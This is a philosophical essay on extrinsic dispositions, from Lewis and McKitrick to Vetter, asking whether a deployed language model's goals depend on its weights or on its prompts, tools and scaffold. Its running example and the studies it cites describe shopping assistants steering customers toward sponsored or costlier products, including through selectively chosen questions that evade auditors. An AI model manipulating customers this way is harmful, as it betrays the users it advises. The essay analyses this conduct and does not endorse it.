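# Extrinsic dispositions and whether an AI model's goals depend on its prompts, scaffold and deployment

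## Dispositions, goals and the parts of a deployed language model

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, such as a glass's fragility, sugar's solubility or a person's short temper. Philosophers call a disposition extrinsic if an exact copy of the thing could lack it under the same laws of nature. Whether any dispositions are extrinsic is a question in metaphysics, but it also matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask what goals these models have, and a goal looks like a kind of disposition. Companies run exact copies of one model in many settings at once, with different instructions and tools, and the copies behave differently.

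Suppose a developer licenses one language model to two organisations, an electronics retailer and a consumers' association. Each builds a shopping assistant on it and writes a system prompt, text that the deployer places before the conversation to instruct the model. The retailer instructs the model to maximise sales, and the association instructs it to protect the customer's interests. A woman whose washing machine has broken asks both assistants what to buy. The retailer's assistant recommends a £900 machine with an extended warranty, while the association's recommends a £400 machine and advises against the warranty. Both assistants run on the same weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the network turns input into output.

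What the woman saw fits two descriptions. There could be one thing with one goal, perhaps the goal of doing whatever the system prompt asks, or two things with two goals that share a component. If there is one thing, a researcher who has examined the buyer's assistant already knows the goal of the seller's assistant, but if there are two, she still has to examine the seller's assistant.

Writers on commercial AI often treat each deployment as a separate system. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends that merchants leave the general-purpose adviser on the buyer's side and build a separate sales agent with an openly commercial role, verified facts about the merchant and tools to complete a purchase. None of these requires separate weights. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) likewise compares user-facing products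 without regard to the underlying model family. Experimenters, by contrast, usually report their results by model.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, and they came close to building the two assistants. They had models recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. In one part of the study, they told each model to act only for the customer, only for the booking company, or for both equally. Many models shifted in the expected direction, though often not all the way. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more under nearly every version of the instruction than with no such instruction, often over 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, run without extended thinking, recommended it much less whichever party it was told to serve. So the example is idealised in assuming that both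 prompts work.

### Dispositions and duplicates

A glass's fragility is the textbook example of a disposition. Breaking is its manifestation, and being struck is one of its circumstances of manifestation, the conditions that trigger a disposition the glass already has. The corresponding conditional is "if the glass were struck, it would break." No actual behaviour is necessary for an object to have its dispositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out, so a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Similarly, an assistant could be disposed to lie about warranties even if no customer has ever asked about one.

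Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine went further and took the conditional as a definition: a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Few philosophers now accept this without amendment. A glass wrapped in thick packing would survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. The conditional is still a good but fallible guide to what a disposition is. It is also vague about which outcomes and triggers count, for "disposed to sell" as well as for "fragile". Shattering manifests fragility, but it is unclear whether splintering or the collapse of a house of cards does, and whether twisting counts as a trigger or only striking.

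Two things are duplicates if they are exactly alike in themselves, whatever their surroundings. Two coins that matched atom for atom would be duplicates. A property is intrinsic if duplicates must share it, and extrinsic if they can differ in it. The two coins must both be round, for example, but one can be in Maria's pocket while the other is in a fountain. These definitions compare duplicates under the same laws of nature, since the same arrangement of atoms might behave quite differently under other laws.

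Fragility, like roundness, seems to be an intrinsic property. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* traces a vase's fragility to its irregular atomic structure, which a duplicate vase would share. The philosopher David Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic, but Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that many ordinary ones are extrinsic.

No two real vases are exact duplicates, so for vases the question is hypothetical. But model weights can be copied exactly, and data centres hold many copies of the same file. The bearer of a disposition or goal is the thing that has it. If the bearer of an assistant's goal is the weights, and goals are intrinsic, then the seller's assistant and the buyer's assistant have the same goal, even though they treated the woman with the broken washing machine differently. Someone who accepts this will say that the assistants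 have the same disposition and behaved differently because their circumstances differed, just as the same glass breaks on stone and survives on carpet. Anyone who thinks the goals differ has to reject one of the two assumptions, and say either that the bearer is something larger than the weights or that duplicates can differ in their goals.

### What is running when the assistant answers

Choosing between these positions requires some knowledge of what could bear a disposition or goal. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that receives "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "mat" and "banana". To compute these probabilities, the model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of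 computation. At each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Software then picks a token according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred runs.

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast these temporary states with the more permanent weights. Some activations are kept after the step that produced them, however, because recomputing them for every new token would be wasteful. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) describes how this works. For each token, each attention unit produces a "key", which indexes what kind of information is present there, and a "value", which carries the information itself. The system stores both as cached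 activations. To process a later token, it forms a "query", compares it with the stored keys, and draws on each stored value in proportion to how well its key matches. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, processes the 101st token of a text, it uses 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

The cache complicates the claim that the two assistants are duplicates. The system prompt comes at the start of the text, and the activations for each later token depend on the text before it. When the woman types the same question to both assistants, they therefore compute and store different activations for her words. Their weights are identical, but their running processes differ from the system prompt onwards. However, the weights and the text determine what the cache contains, so if an operator deletes it, the model can recompute it,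 apart from small rounding differences.

A model's context window is all the text it can take in at one time. It holds the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and whatever its tools have returned, so the deployer writes only part of it. The user's messages can greatly change what the model does. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment on ten models with downloadable weights, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user's message also asked, in about thirty tokens, for a neutral comparison table first, even though the sponsorship instruction was still in the system prompt.

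Tools are functions, such as a product search, that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The scaffold is the software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and controls when it is called again. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) includes the full prompts for a working example, in which participants chose an e-book with help from one of five models. One tool fetched five books from a catalogue and another displayed them. A randomly chosen fifth of all the books were sponsored. When the model was prompted to ignore sponsorship, 26.8% of participants picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when it was prompted to push those books.

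Part of the gap may come from a difference between the prompts other than the change of objective. The persuading prompt had the model write its own description of each book, which gave it an extra way to influence people, while under the neutral prompt the display showed the catalogue's text. In both versions the display also put the sponsored book first, so some of the commercial steering came from the software, not from the weights or anything the model wrote.

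Many scaffolds also keep memory files, which are notes saved from one conversation and loaded into the context window of a later one. If the retailer's scaffold records that the woman conceded on price last time, its assistant starts the next conversation with different text in its context window but the same weights.

| Part | Who sets it | Does it change during a conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by training; sometimes the deployer, by further training | No |
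| System prompt | The deployer | Usually not |
| Rest of the context window | The user, the model and the tools | Yes, with every message and tool result |
| Cached activations | Nobody directly; they follow from the weights and the text | Yes, with every token |
| Sampling | The developer or deployer chooses the settings | The settings usually stay fixed; each pick involves chance |
| Tools and permissions | The deployer, sometimes with the user's consent | The list is usually fixed; the results vary |
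| Scaffold | Whoever builds the product | The code stays the same; what it stores and does next can change |
| Memory files | The model or scaffold writes them; users can often edit them | Yes, and they outlast the conversation |

The first row needs a caution, because two systems that people call "the same model" may not have the same weights. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas Wu and colleagues' figures implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues suggest, as the simplest explanation, that the name covers several versions and that OpenAI had trained the model further in the meantime. Deployers can also change the weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists extra training on shopping data among the usual ingredients of a shopping assistant, and a retailer that did this would no longer be running the same weights as the association.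 In the example, neither organisation has trained the model further.

An assistant may give different answers to the same question because its outputs are sampled. Claims about its dispositions are therefore mostly claims about how often it behaves in a certain way, which is why Wu and colleagues ran a hundred trials for each combination of conditions.

### What counts as a goal

A goal here is a stable disposition to bring about some outcome by whatever means the circumstances call for. This flexibility distinguishes a goal from a habit. A web banner that always shows the most expensive washing machine promotes expensive machines, but it does nothing different when the customer scrolls past. The seller's assistant has a goal of selling if it offers instalments when the customer balks at the price, mentions the quiet motor when she complains about noise, and tries to sell her a cheaper machine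 when she rejects the expensive one. The means can be hard to spot. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that steers a purchase by its choice of questions. It asks about the attribute on which the sponsored product excels, receives a truthful answer, and makes a recommendation that follows from that answer. An auditor who checked only the final ranking would find nothing wrong with it.

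This definition is close to one by MacDermott and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) quote and criticise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. On that account, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese, wherever the cheese is in the maze, has cheese as its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. Their worry applies to the seller's assistant, whose behaviour might fit "maximise sales", "maximise revenue" and "please the retailer" equally well until a case arises in which those goals would lead to different actions. This seems a good reason to specify the outcome and the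 range of circumstances when attributing a goal. It is a weaker reason to stop attributing goals, since we call things fragile even though fragility has no sharp boundary either.

Failure to reach an outcome is also poor evidence that a system lacks the goal. The seller's assistant might have no tool for taking payment, or be bad at persuading people. Prompts can affect competence as well as aims. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that merely assigning a demographic persona to a model that acts through tools can make it worse at its tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard credit Everitt and colleagues with one remedy, which is to measure first what a system can do and then how much of that ability it puts into the task.

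Philosophers generally agree that beliefs involve dispositions. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, observes that believing something involves being prone to act in ways that fit the belief when the occasion arises. Some philosophers, such as Goldstein and Levinstein, hold that beliefs and desires also need internal representations, which are states inside the system that carry information about the world and help to produce what it does. They find strong evidence for these in language models. In one study they cite, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have sufficiently robust dispositions to act. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026)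 tests both behaviour and representations, by changing the grid through which a model has to navigate and by searching its activations for information about the goal.

Requiring representations does not settle what has the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein in the first instance assign representation to the language model and dispositions to act to the chatbot built on top of it. In the seller's assistant, a state that represented "sell the £900 machine" would be a pattern of activations that the shared weights produced from a text only the retailer supplied. That state could belong to the weights, which make such patterns possible, or to the process that contains it, which ends with the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin note that the question arises even for someone who regards talk of a model's mental states as a useful fiction. The candidates they discuss include the model, the single running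 conversation and the persona, which is the character the model adopts.

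## McKitrick's argument that duplicates can differ in their dispositions

McKitrick attacks a principle that Lewis (1997) stated in *Finkish Dispositions*. If two things are exact intrinsic duplicates and the same laws of nature apply to both, "then they are disposed alike". The principle also covers merely possible duplicates and one thing at two times. Suppose someone moves a glass from a shelf into a crate without changing it intrinsically. The glass in the crate is then a duplicate of the glass on the shelf, so by Lewis's principle it has kept every disposition it had.

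The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists D. M. Armstrong, George Molnar, J. L. Mackie and D. H. Mellor among the other philosophers who have accepted the principle. Seungbae Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017) adds Mark Johnston.

It is easy to see why so many accepted that duplicates must have the same dispositions. A factory that wants to know how hard a blow its glasses can take breaks a few from each batch and draws a conclusion about the rest, without asking where they will end up. Glasses from one batch are nearly duplicates, and it would be odd if sending one to another country could make it sturdy.

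Lewis used the principle as a premise in arguing against the definition of dispositions by conditionals, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine had accepted. C. B. Martin had already found counterexamples to this definition, using what philosophers now call finks. A fink removes or adds a disposition just as its trigger occurs. One of Lewis's examples is a live wire with a fast circuit breaker. The wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, but if someone did touch it, the breaker would cut the current before it could kill them.

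A defender of the definition might reply that such a thing also has a protective disposition, and that once we count both, it is not really disposed to do harm. To block this reply, Lewis imagined a sorcerer who is fond of one particular glass, a duplicate of the others from its production line. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but he watches it and is resolved to cast a spell the moment anything strikes it, so that it stops being fragile before it can break. The other glasses are fragile, so by the principle his glass is fragile too. The others are not disposed to lose their fragility when struck, so neither is his. The protective disposition therefore belongs to the sorcerer, and his glass is fragile even though it would not break if struck.

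Lewis admitted that the conditional definition also has some plausibility. He called the case a "tug-of-war" between two attractive ideas and judged the definition the less compelling one. Most people would share that judgement about a glass, but the principle covers every disposition, and Lewis does not argue for it beyond its appeal in such cases. According to the encyclopedia, Sungho Choi argued in 2009 that if the principle is false, Lewis's defence of Martin fails. Lewis could perhaps rely instead on a narrower premise, that fragility and the disposition to lose it are both intrinsic. That premise would be enough for the sorcerer's glass, and McKitrick's argument would not count against it.

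### Four marks of a disposition

McKitrick published her argument in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). Philosophers disagree about how to define a disposition, so she works from four marks by which we can recognise one:

1. It has a characteristic manifestation.
2. There are circumstances in which that manifestation occurs.
3. A counterfactual is typically true of the things that have it: if the thing were in those circumstances, the manifestation would occur.
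4. A phrase of the form "the disposition to..." refers to it.

Fragility has the first three, and it has the fourth because "fragility" refers to the disposition to break when struck. The counterfactual only has to be "typically" true, so the sorcerer's glass still counts as fragile although the counterfactual is false of it.

The phrase in the fourth mark excludes properties for which a counterfactual merely happens to be true. If someone correctly counted the corners of a triangular table, the answer would be three. But "triangular" does not mean "disposed to yield the answer three", and most people would say that a triangle's shape is not a disposition. Johnston (1992) had proposed a similar test in *How to Speak of the Colors*. The concept of a property is the concept of a disposition if we can know, without investigating the world, that the property is identical to a disposition to produce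 a certain result in certain things under certain conditions. On one theory of colour, for example, redness is the disposition to look red to standard perceivers under standard conditions. Johnston did not let such theories fill in these details with phrases like "whatever it takes", since anyone could do that without knowing what the conditions were.

None of the four marks requires the property to be intrinsic or extrinsic, so using them leaves open whether a disposition can be extrinsic. Someone who thinks that every disposition is intrinsic may want to add intrinsicness as a fifth mark, but would need a reason for doing so.

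### The argument and its examples

The argument itself is short:

1. Any property with all four marks is a disposition.
2. Some properties, such as weight and vulnerability, have all four marks.
3. Duplicates under the same laws can differ in these properties.
4. A property in which duplicates under the same laws can differ is extrinsic.
5. Therefore, some dispositions are extrinsic.

The fourth premise is just the definition of "extrinsic", and the conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of the other three. Lewis's principle covers all dispositions, so one good counterexample would refute it.

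A disposition may have circumstances of possession as well as circumstances of manifestation. Circumstances of possession must hold for a thing to have the disposition at all. In each of McKitrick's examples, at least one of them is a fact outside the thing.

| Property | Manifestation | Circumstances of manifestation | Outside fact on which possession depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key's power to open a certain front door | The door unlocks | Someone puts the key in the door's lock and turns it | Which lock the door has |
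| Weight | A scale gives a certain reading | The thing rests on a scale | The strength of gravity where the thing is |
| A city's vulnerability to missiles | The city suffers damage | An enemy fires at it | Whether another country's missile shield covers it |
| Visibility | Someone sees the thing | An observer looks in its direction | Whether anything hides it |
| Recognisability | Someone recognises the person | Someone sees the person | Whether people already know what the person looks like |

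The example of the key comes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. A key on his key chain can open locks of a certain design, including the one on his front door. The key would have to change shape to lose the power to open locks of that design, but it loses the power to open his front door if a locksmith fits a different lock. Shoemaker did not think that the power to open his front door was a genuine property of the key. He compared its loss to a mere Cambridge change, in which something new becomes true of a thing that has not itself changed, as when a man becomes an uncle because his sister has a baby. McKitrick treats the power as genuine. It has the four marks of a disposition, and the key can lose it without itself changing, so it is an extrinsic disposition.

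McKitrick's example of weight, which she took from Stephen Yablo, is harder to dismiss because people measure weight every day. She defines a thing's weight, roughly, as its disposition to produce a certain reading on a properly built scale in the local gravity. A woman with a mass of 60 kilograms weighs about 132 pounds on Earth and about 22 on the Moon. Her mass and the laws of nature are the same in both places, but her weight is different. A physicist might object that this is not what "weight" means. McKitrick replies that the property she has defined is a disposition in which duplicates can differ, whatever we call it.

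The example depends on the phrase "where the thing is". Suppose someone instead defined weight as the disposition to produce a certain reading in gravity as strong as Earth's. The woman would then have the same weight on the Moon, because it would still be true there that a scale would read 132 pounds if gravity were that strong. The strength of gravity would be part of the circumstances of manifestation rather than the circumstances of possession, so the disposition would be intrinsic. We can say that she has both dispositions, and McKitrick needs only one of them to be extrinsic. But the disposition in each of McKitrick's examples can be redefined in the same way, and much of the later dispute is about whether this replaces the extrinsic disposition or merely adds an intrinsic one.

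In the missile case, a city is safe because another country operates a shield that would destroy any missile fired at it. If the operators switch the shield off, the city becomes vulnerable, although nothing inside it has changed. The shield has to be foreign because, if the interceptors were inside the city, one could say that the city itself had changed. In her doctoral thesis, *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) had used a simpler version, in which a vulnerable object becomes less vulnerable when someone builds a fortress around it.

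The shielded city is like a glass in a packing crate, because in both cases something outside the object would prevent the damage. Yet we say that the packed glass is still fragile, while few people would say that the shielded city is still as vulnerable as it was. This seems to be because we use "fragile" to describe what an object is like wherever it goes, and "vulnerable" to describe how much danger it is in in its current situation. A defender of Lewis's principle can insist instead that the city is just as vulnerable as before, and that the shield only stops the vulnerability from showing. That seems less natural, because it implies that a government could spend billions on a missile shield without making any of its cities less vulnerable.

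With visibility, the outside fact is whatever comes between a thing and the people who might see it. If one of two duplicate statues in a museum stands in the open and the other is under a dust sheet, only the first is visible. Visibility is still a disposition, since a statue can be visible in an empty room. In another sense, even the covered statue is visible because, unlike clean air, it reflects light that human eyes can detect. Visibility in that sense may well be intrinsic, at least if we hold fixed what human eyes are like. McKitrick relies on the general principle that if an unambiguous predicate applies to a thing in one environment and not to its perfect duplicate in another, the two differ in an extrinsic property. Because "visible" is ambiguous, we have to choose a sense before applying the principle. McKitrick's argument needs only the sense in which a lighthouse becomes visible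 to a sailor when the fog lifts.

Recognisability depends on what other people remember. If a singer goes on a long retreat just before her first hit, strangers may recognise her on the street when she returns. She became recognisable while she was away, through changes in millions of other people. An exact duplicate of her would not be recognisable if she lived somewhere that nobody had ever seen a face like hers, though people in the singer's own town would mistake the duplicate for the singer.

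The power to open one particular door is a weaker example than weight, vulnerability or visibility, because a sceptic could say that philosophers made it up by putting a door's address into a description. "Weight", "vulnerable" and "visible" are ordinary words that we use to predict what will happen. According to the encyclopedia, examples like these make it hard to dismiss extrinsic dispositions as spurious, and Lewis's principle has turned out to be false. McKitrick answers three objections in the same paper, but Park rejects both her definition of an extrinsic disposition and all of her examples.

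### Two arguments that dispositions must be intrinsic

McKitrick also looks for reasons to believe that all dispositions are intrinsic, and finds no good ones. One possible reason is that being intrinsic is part of the concept of a disposition. On this view, ascribing a disposition to a thing describes how the thing is in itself, and anyone who calls a city's vulnerability an extrinsic disposition has misunderstood the word "disposition".

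Johnston's account of dispositions comes close to this. He sets aside "bare" dispositions, which nothing intrinsic to any object would explain. He says any other disposition is the property of having intrinsic features that would, except in odd cases, cause the manifestation in the right circumstances. In the glass, these are the bonds between its atoms. According to the encyclopedia, Lewis's revised analysis also requires an intrinsic property that would cause the manifestation if the object kept it for long enough.

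A definition can settle the question only if we have reason to accept it, and Johnston himself called his "inevitably somewhat stipulative". If we reserved the word "disposition" for intrinsic properties, weight and vulnerability would still have a manifestation, a trigger and a counterfactual, and we would need a new word for what they share with fragility. The sentence "the city is disposed to suffer damage in an attack, but only while the shield is off" does not sound contradictory, though we would expect it to if the ordinary concept of a disposition required it to be intrinsic.

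Johnston's definition may not rule out extrinsic dispositions. The key has an intrinsic feature, its shape, that would cause the front door to unlock if someone turned the key in it. After the locksmith changes the lock, the key has the same shape but would no longer unlock the door. The definition requires the feature to be intrinsic but allows what it would cause to depend on the surroundings. Since changing a lock is ordinary, a defender of the principle could not easily count the new lock among the "oddities".

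Armstrong's argument starts from the packed glass. It can be set out like this:

1. A fragile glass in thick packing would not break if someone dropped it.
2. The glass in the packing is still fragile.
3. So the packing changes what would happen to the glass without changing whether it is fragile.
4. So whether a thing has a disposition does not depend on its surroundings.
5. Therefore, dispositions are intrinsic.

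Few people would dispute Armstrong's claim about the glass. Johnston explains that when a glass cup breaks, a few bonds break first, then the cup deforms, and only then do enough bonds break to shatter it. Packing prevents the deformation. Johnston calls this masking, because the packing blocks the manifestation of a disposition that the cup still has. He calls the opposite case mimicking. A gold chalice is not fragile, but an angel who finds it garish has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would break if dropped, yet it is no more fragile than any other gold chalice. Both cases suggest that an object's fragility depends only on the object itself.

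McKitrick's complaint that the argument begs the question is about why we should believe the packed glass is still fragile. If the reason is that packing changes only the glass's surroundings, Armstrong has assumed what he set out to show, that surroundings make no difference to dispositions. He could instead appeal to ordinary judgement, since people call packed glasses fragile and write the word on the box. That avoids the circular reasoning, but then the evidence covers only the cases people have judged.

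McKitrick also objects that Armstrong generalises too hastily. He draws a conclusion about all dispositions from one disposition, the glass's fragility, and one change of surroundings. It would be just as hasty to observe that the shield makes the city less vulnerable and conclude that all dispositions are extrinsic. Together, the glass and the city support the view that some dispositions depend on surroundings and others do not. The sorcerer's glass and the gold chalice add little support for Armstrong's generalisation, because they are also cases of fragility.

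### Mental states

McKitrick suggests that whether all dispositions are intrinsic matters for the philosophy of mind. If they are, and mental states such as beliefs and desires are dispositions, then mental states are intrinsic, and two people who were exactly alike inside would have to share all their beliefs and desires.

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. Many philosophers, following Putnam and Tyler Burge, conclude that a woman on Earth has beliefs about water while her counterpart on the other planet has beliefs about the other liquid, even if the two women are the same inside in every way that matters. Someone who accepted this, and also believed that all dispositions are intrinsic, would have to deny that beliefs are dispositions. If McKitrick is right, beliefs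 could be extrinsic dispositions.

McKitrick removes a premise from an argument that mental states are intrinsic, but the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. She does not claim that all dispositions are extrinsic, or that mental ones are. Her argument allows that fragility is intrinsic, as Armstrong thought, and that a person's short temper might be too. Similarly, someone might argue that because goals are dispositions, copies of a model's weights must share their goals whatever their prompts. Without Lewis's principle, that conclusion does not follow, but it may still be true.

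Showing that a particular mental disposition is extrinsic takes a further example, which Briggs and Nolan offer in *Epistemic Dispositions*. They begin with the disposition to go bankrupt, which has nothing to do with belief. A person can acquire this disposition because house prices fall or her creditors' mood changes, even if she never watches the news or speaks to a creditor. They then argue that dispositions to believe can vary in the same way.

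Briggs and Nolan discuss a man named Adolf, who has a rare and usually fatal brain condition and believes that he has it. In one version, he believes it because reliable doctors told him, and they would not have done so if he were healthy. In the other, which Ben Bronner devised as an objection to an earlier paper of theirs, he believes it because a man called Olaf has hired actors to pose as doctors and is putting a drug in his food that imitates the symptoms. Bronner held that Adolf's dispositions are the same in both versions. Briggs and Nolan reply that the Adolf with real doctors is disposed not to believe that he is ill if he is healthy, whereas the Adolf with fake doctors is disposed to believe it either way. Apart from the effects of the drug, the two men are alike inside, so their dispositions differ because of the people around them.

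Briggs and Nolan anticipate the suspicion that their cases differ only in what would happen, not in Adolf's dispositions. They reply with a third version, in which Olaf deceives Adolf in the same way but Adolf is healthy. This Adolf believes that he is ill when he is not, and he seems disposed to do so. They find it plausible that the deceived Adolf has the same dispositions whether he is ill or healthy.

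A defender of Lewis's principle could reply that all of these Adolfs have the same disposition, to believe people who look and talk like doctors, and differ only in whom they meet. That description may be better for a psychologist who wants to know how gullible Adolf is, but it is worse for someone who wants to know whether his belief about his health can be trusted, because that depends on whether he would still hold it if he were well. Briggs and Nolan acknowledge that their lesson about extrinsic dispositions is controversial, and the Adolf example is unlikely to persuade someone who already rejects the shielded city example.

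### The later book

McKitrick's later book, *Dispositional Pluralism* (2018), gives a chapter to extrinsic dispositions as part of a much broader view, on which dispositions are abundant and varied. They can be intrinsic or extrinsic, they can need a trigger or manifest spontaneously or all the time, and only some of them help to cause their manifestations. They are all dispositions because of their connection to facts about what would happen in certain circumstances. McKitrick still denies that we can translate talk of dispositions into counterfactuals, and so does not revive the old definition by conditionals.

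In the closing chapter, *Conclusion*, McKitrick claims that our evidence for extrinsic dispositions is about as good as our evidence for intrinsic ones. This seems fair if the evidence is how we talk and what we can predict. A general who calls a city vulnerable is saying what would happen to it if it were attacked, and a removal man who calls a vase fragile is saying what would happen to it if it were handled carelessly. Either can be right before anything has happened. McKitrick also applies the view to ethics, arguing that the potentiality of an embryo or a patient is best understood as an extrinsic disposition. If so, an embryo in a freezer and an exact duplicate in a womb could differ in their potential.

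Pluralism makes extrinsic dispositions easier to accept, but it also makes accepting them less significant. If almost any stable fact about what would happen to a thing gives it a disposition, we should expect some dispositions to depend on locks, gravity or foreign governments. A critic who believes in far fewer properties can accept all of McKitrick's sentences about keys and cities as true, and still maintain that an intrinsic disposition and a fact about the surroundings together make each one true.

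## Whether extrinsic dispositions are only intrinsic ones redescribed

According to such a critic, replacing the lock on Shoemaker's front door changed the door but not the key, which could still open every lock of the old design. McKitrick would then be right about the facts, but she would have described an intrinsic disposition in terms of the key's surroundings and mistaken that description for an additional property.

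### The contents of a pocket

We sometimes pick out an intrinsic property by mentioning something outside the thing that has it. Suppose Maria has only a coin in her pocket and says that a button has the shape of her pocket's contents. She might mean roundness, which is an intrinsic property. Philosophers call this the rigid reading, because the pocket only fixes which property she means. If she later swaps the coin for a matchbox, the button still has that property. On the non-rigid reading, she means the extrinsic property of matching whatever shape the pocket's contents happen to have. The button then loses the property when she makes the swap, although the button itself hasn't changed.

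A critic can use this ambiguity to accuse McKitrick of using one phrase in two senses. Read rigidly, "the power to open the front door" means the power to open locks of the design now on the door, which is an intrinsic disposition. Read non-rigidly, it means fitting whatever lock the door has. That is extrinsic, but the critic says it is no more a disposition than matching the contents of a pocket is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar reply to Molnar, that the key's only relevant disposition is to open locks of a certain type.

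McKitrick denies that this reply works, and she needs only the non-rigid reading to do so. On that reading, the key's power has all four of her marks, and duplicates can differ in it. Matching the pocket has none of the four marks, since there is nothing the button would do. The non-rigid reading is also the one people usually want. A tenant who asks which key opens the front door expects a different answer if the landlord changed the lock this morning.

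Shifting standards cannot explain the missile case, because one general can say in a single sentence that the shielded city is safe and its unshielded duplicate is vulnerable, using the same standard for both. This answers a critic who suspects that the differences lie in how we talk. They do in an example from McKitrick (2020), *Potentialities as properties*, where builders would call a wooden beam fragile but antique dealers would not. The beam is the same in both places, and only the speakers' standards differ. McKitrick also quotes the philosopher Barbara Vetter's remark that "reality is not context-sensitive".

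### Whether the intrinsic disposition does all the work

When someone turns the key, its ridges line up the pins in the lock, and any key of that shape would do the same. So the key's intrinsic disposition to open locks of that design seems to fully explain why the door opens, without any contribution from its power to open this particular door.

McKitrick replies that a derived disposition still exists. The key has the power to open the front door because of its own shape and the shape of the lock. It would be odd to treat this explanation as proof that the key has no such power.

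Vetter calls anything a thing can do or undergo a potentiality, and she allows several things to have one jointly. She derives extrinsic potentialities from these joint ones. As Koslicki summarizes the view in *Essentialism vs. Potentialism*, a key and a door together have an intrinsic potentiality for the key to open the door, and because of it the key has an extrinsic potentiality of its own. Pickup (2016), in *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*, takes Vetter to hold that extrinsic potentialities add nothing to the fundamental metaphysics. He also notes that she does not argue that every extrinsic potentiality comes from a joint one, but takes this to follow from her other assumptions.

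Molnar could accept almost all of this and still deny that the key has a further property. He and Vetter would agree about what the key and door are like and what would happen if someone turned the key. They would disagree only about whether a derived property counts as a property, which experiments with locks could not settle.

The objection also conflates the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic with the claim that all dispositions have intrinsic causal bases. A disposition's causal basis is the property that joins with the trigger to bring about the manifestation. Contessa (2010) separates the two claims in a draft abstract for *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?* and argues that extrinsic dispositions are counterexamples to the first but not necessarily to the second. The key's shape could be the entire causal basis of its power to open the front door, even though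 the key would lose that power if the lock changed. If so, the critic is right that the causal basis is intrinsic, but McKitrick is still right that the power is extrinsic.

Park (2017) makes a stronger causal objection in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*. He argues that an extrinsic disposition cannot explain how the key interacts with the door, because the key does not change intrinsically when it gains or loses the disposition. He says that McKitrick herself admits that extrinsic dispositions are causally inert. In the passage he quotes, however, she says only that some philosophers defend the causal power of dispositions by identifying them with intrinsic properties, and that this defence is unavailable for extrinsic ones, so other defences might still work.

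The same problem arises for intrinsic dispositions. According to the encyclopedia, Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that even fragility causes nothing, because the causal basis of the glass's fragility already explains the breaking. Jonathan Schaffer has replied that one sufficient cause does not stop another from being a cause too. If a big round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock might have been enough to break it. Whichever side is right, the argument applies equally to fragility, so it gives no special reason to reject extrinsic dispositions.

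The underlying dispositions may not be intrinsic either. Schwarz's *Dispositions, intrinsicality, and the problem of fit* discusses a puzzle from Neil Williams about a rock and a glass. If the rock is disposed to break a particular glass, that glass cannot be disposed to survive being hit by the rock. The rock's disposition therefore constrains what the glass is like, which seems strange if the disposition is intrinsic to the rock. For everyday purposes, we can avoid the puzzle by naming a kind of glass instead of a particular one. A rock can be disposed to break thin glasses whether or not any particular glass is thin. But Schwarz is arguing against the view that some dispositions are fundamental, and he doubts that any such repair makes fundamental dispositions intrinsic.

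Schwarz also warns against settling the argument by definition. Some philosophers call a property intrinsic if facts about other things don't explain why a thing has it. He points out that on this definition, even being an uncle would be intrinsic if someone declared it fundamental. The test of duplicates avoids this result because an uncle's duplicate might have no siblings.

### Gerrymandered properties

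A gerrymandered property is one with arbitrary boundaries, such as being either a teaspoon or north of Leeds. The critic may say that the power to open Shoemaker's front door is gerrymandered too, because the objects that have it seem to have nothing in common except their relation to one door. A brass key, a plastic copy and a burglar's pick might all have it today, and a different collection of objects would have it after the locksmith changes the lock.

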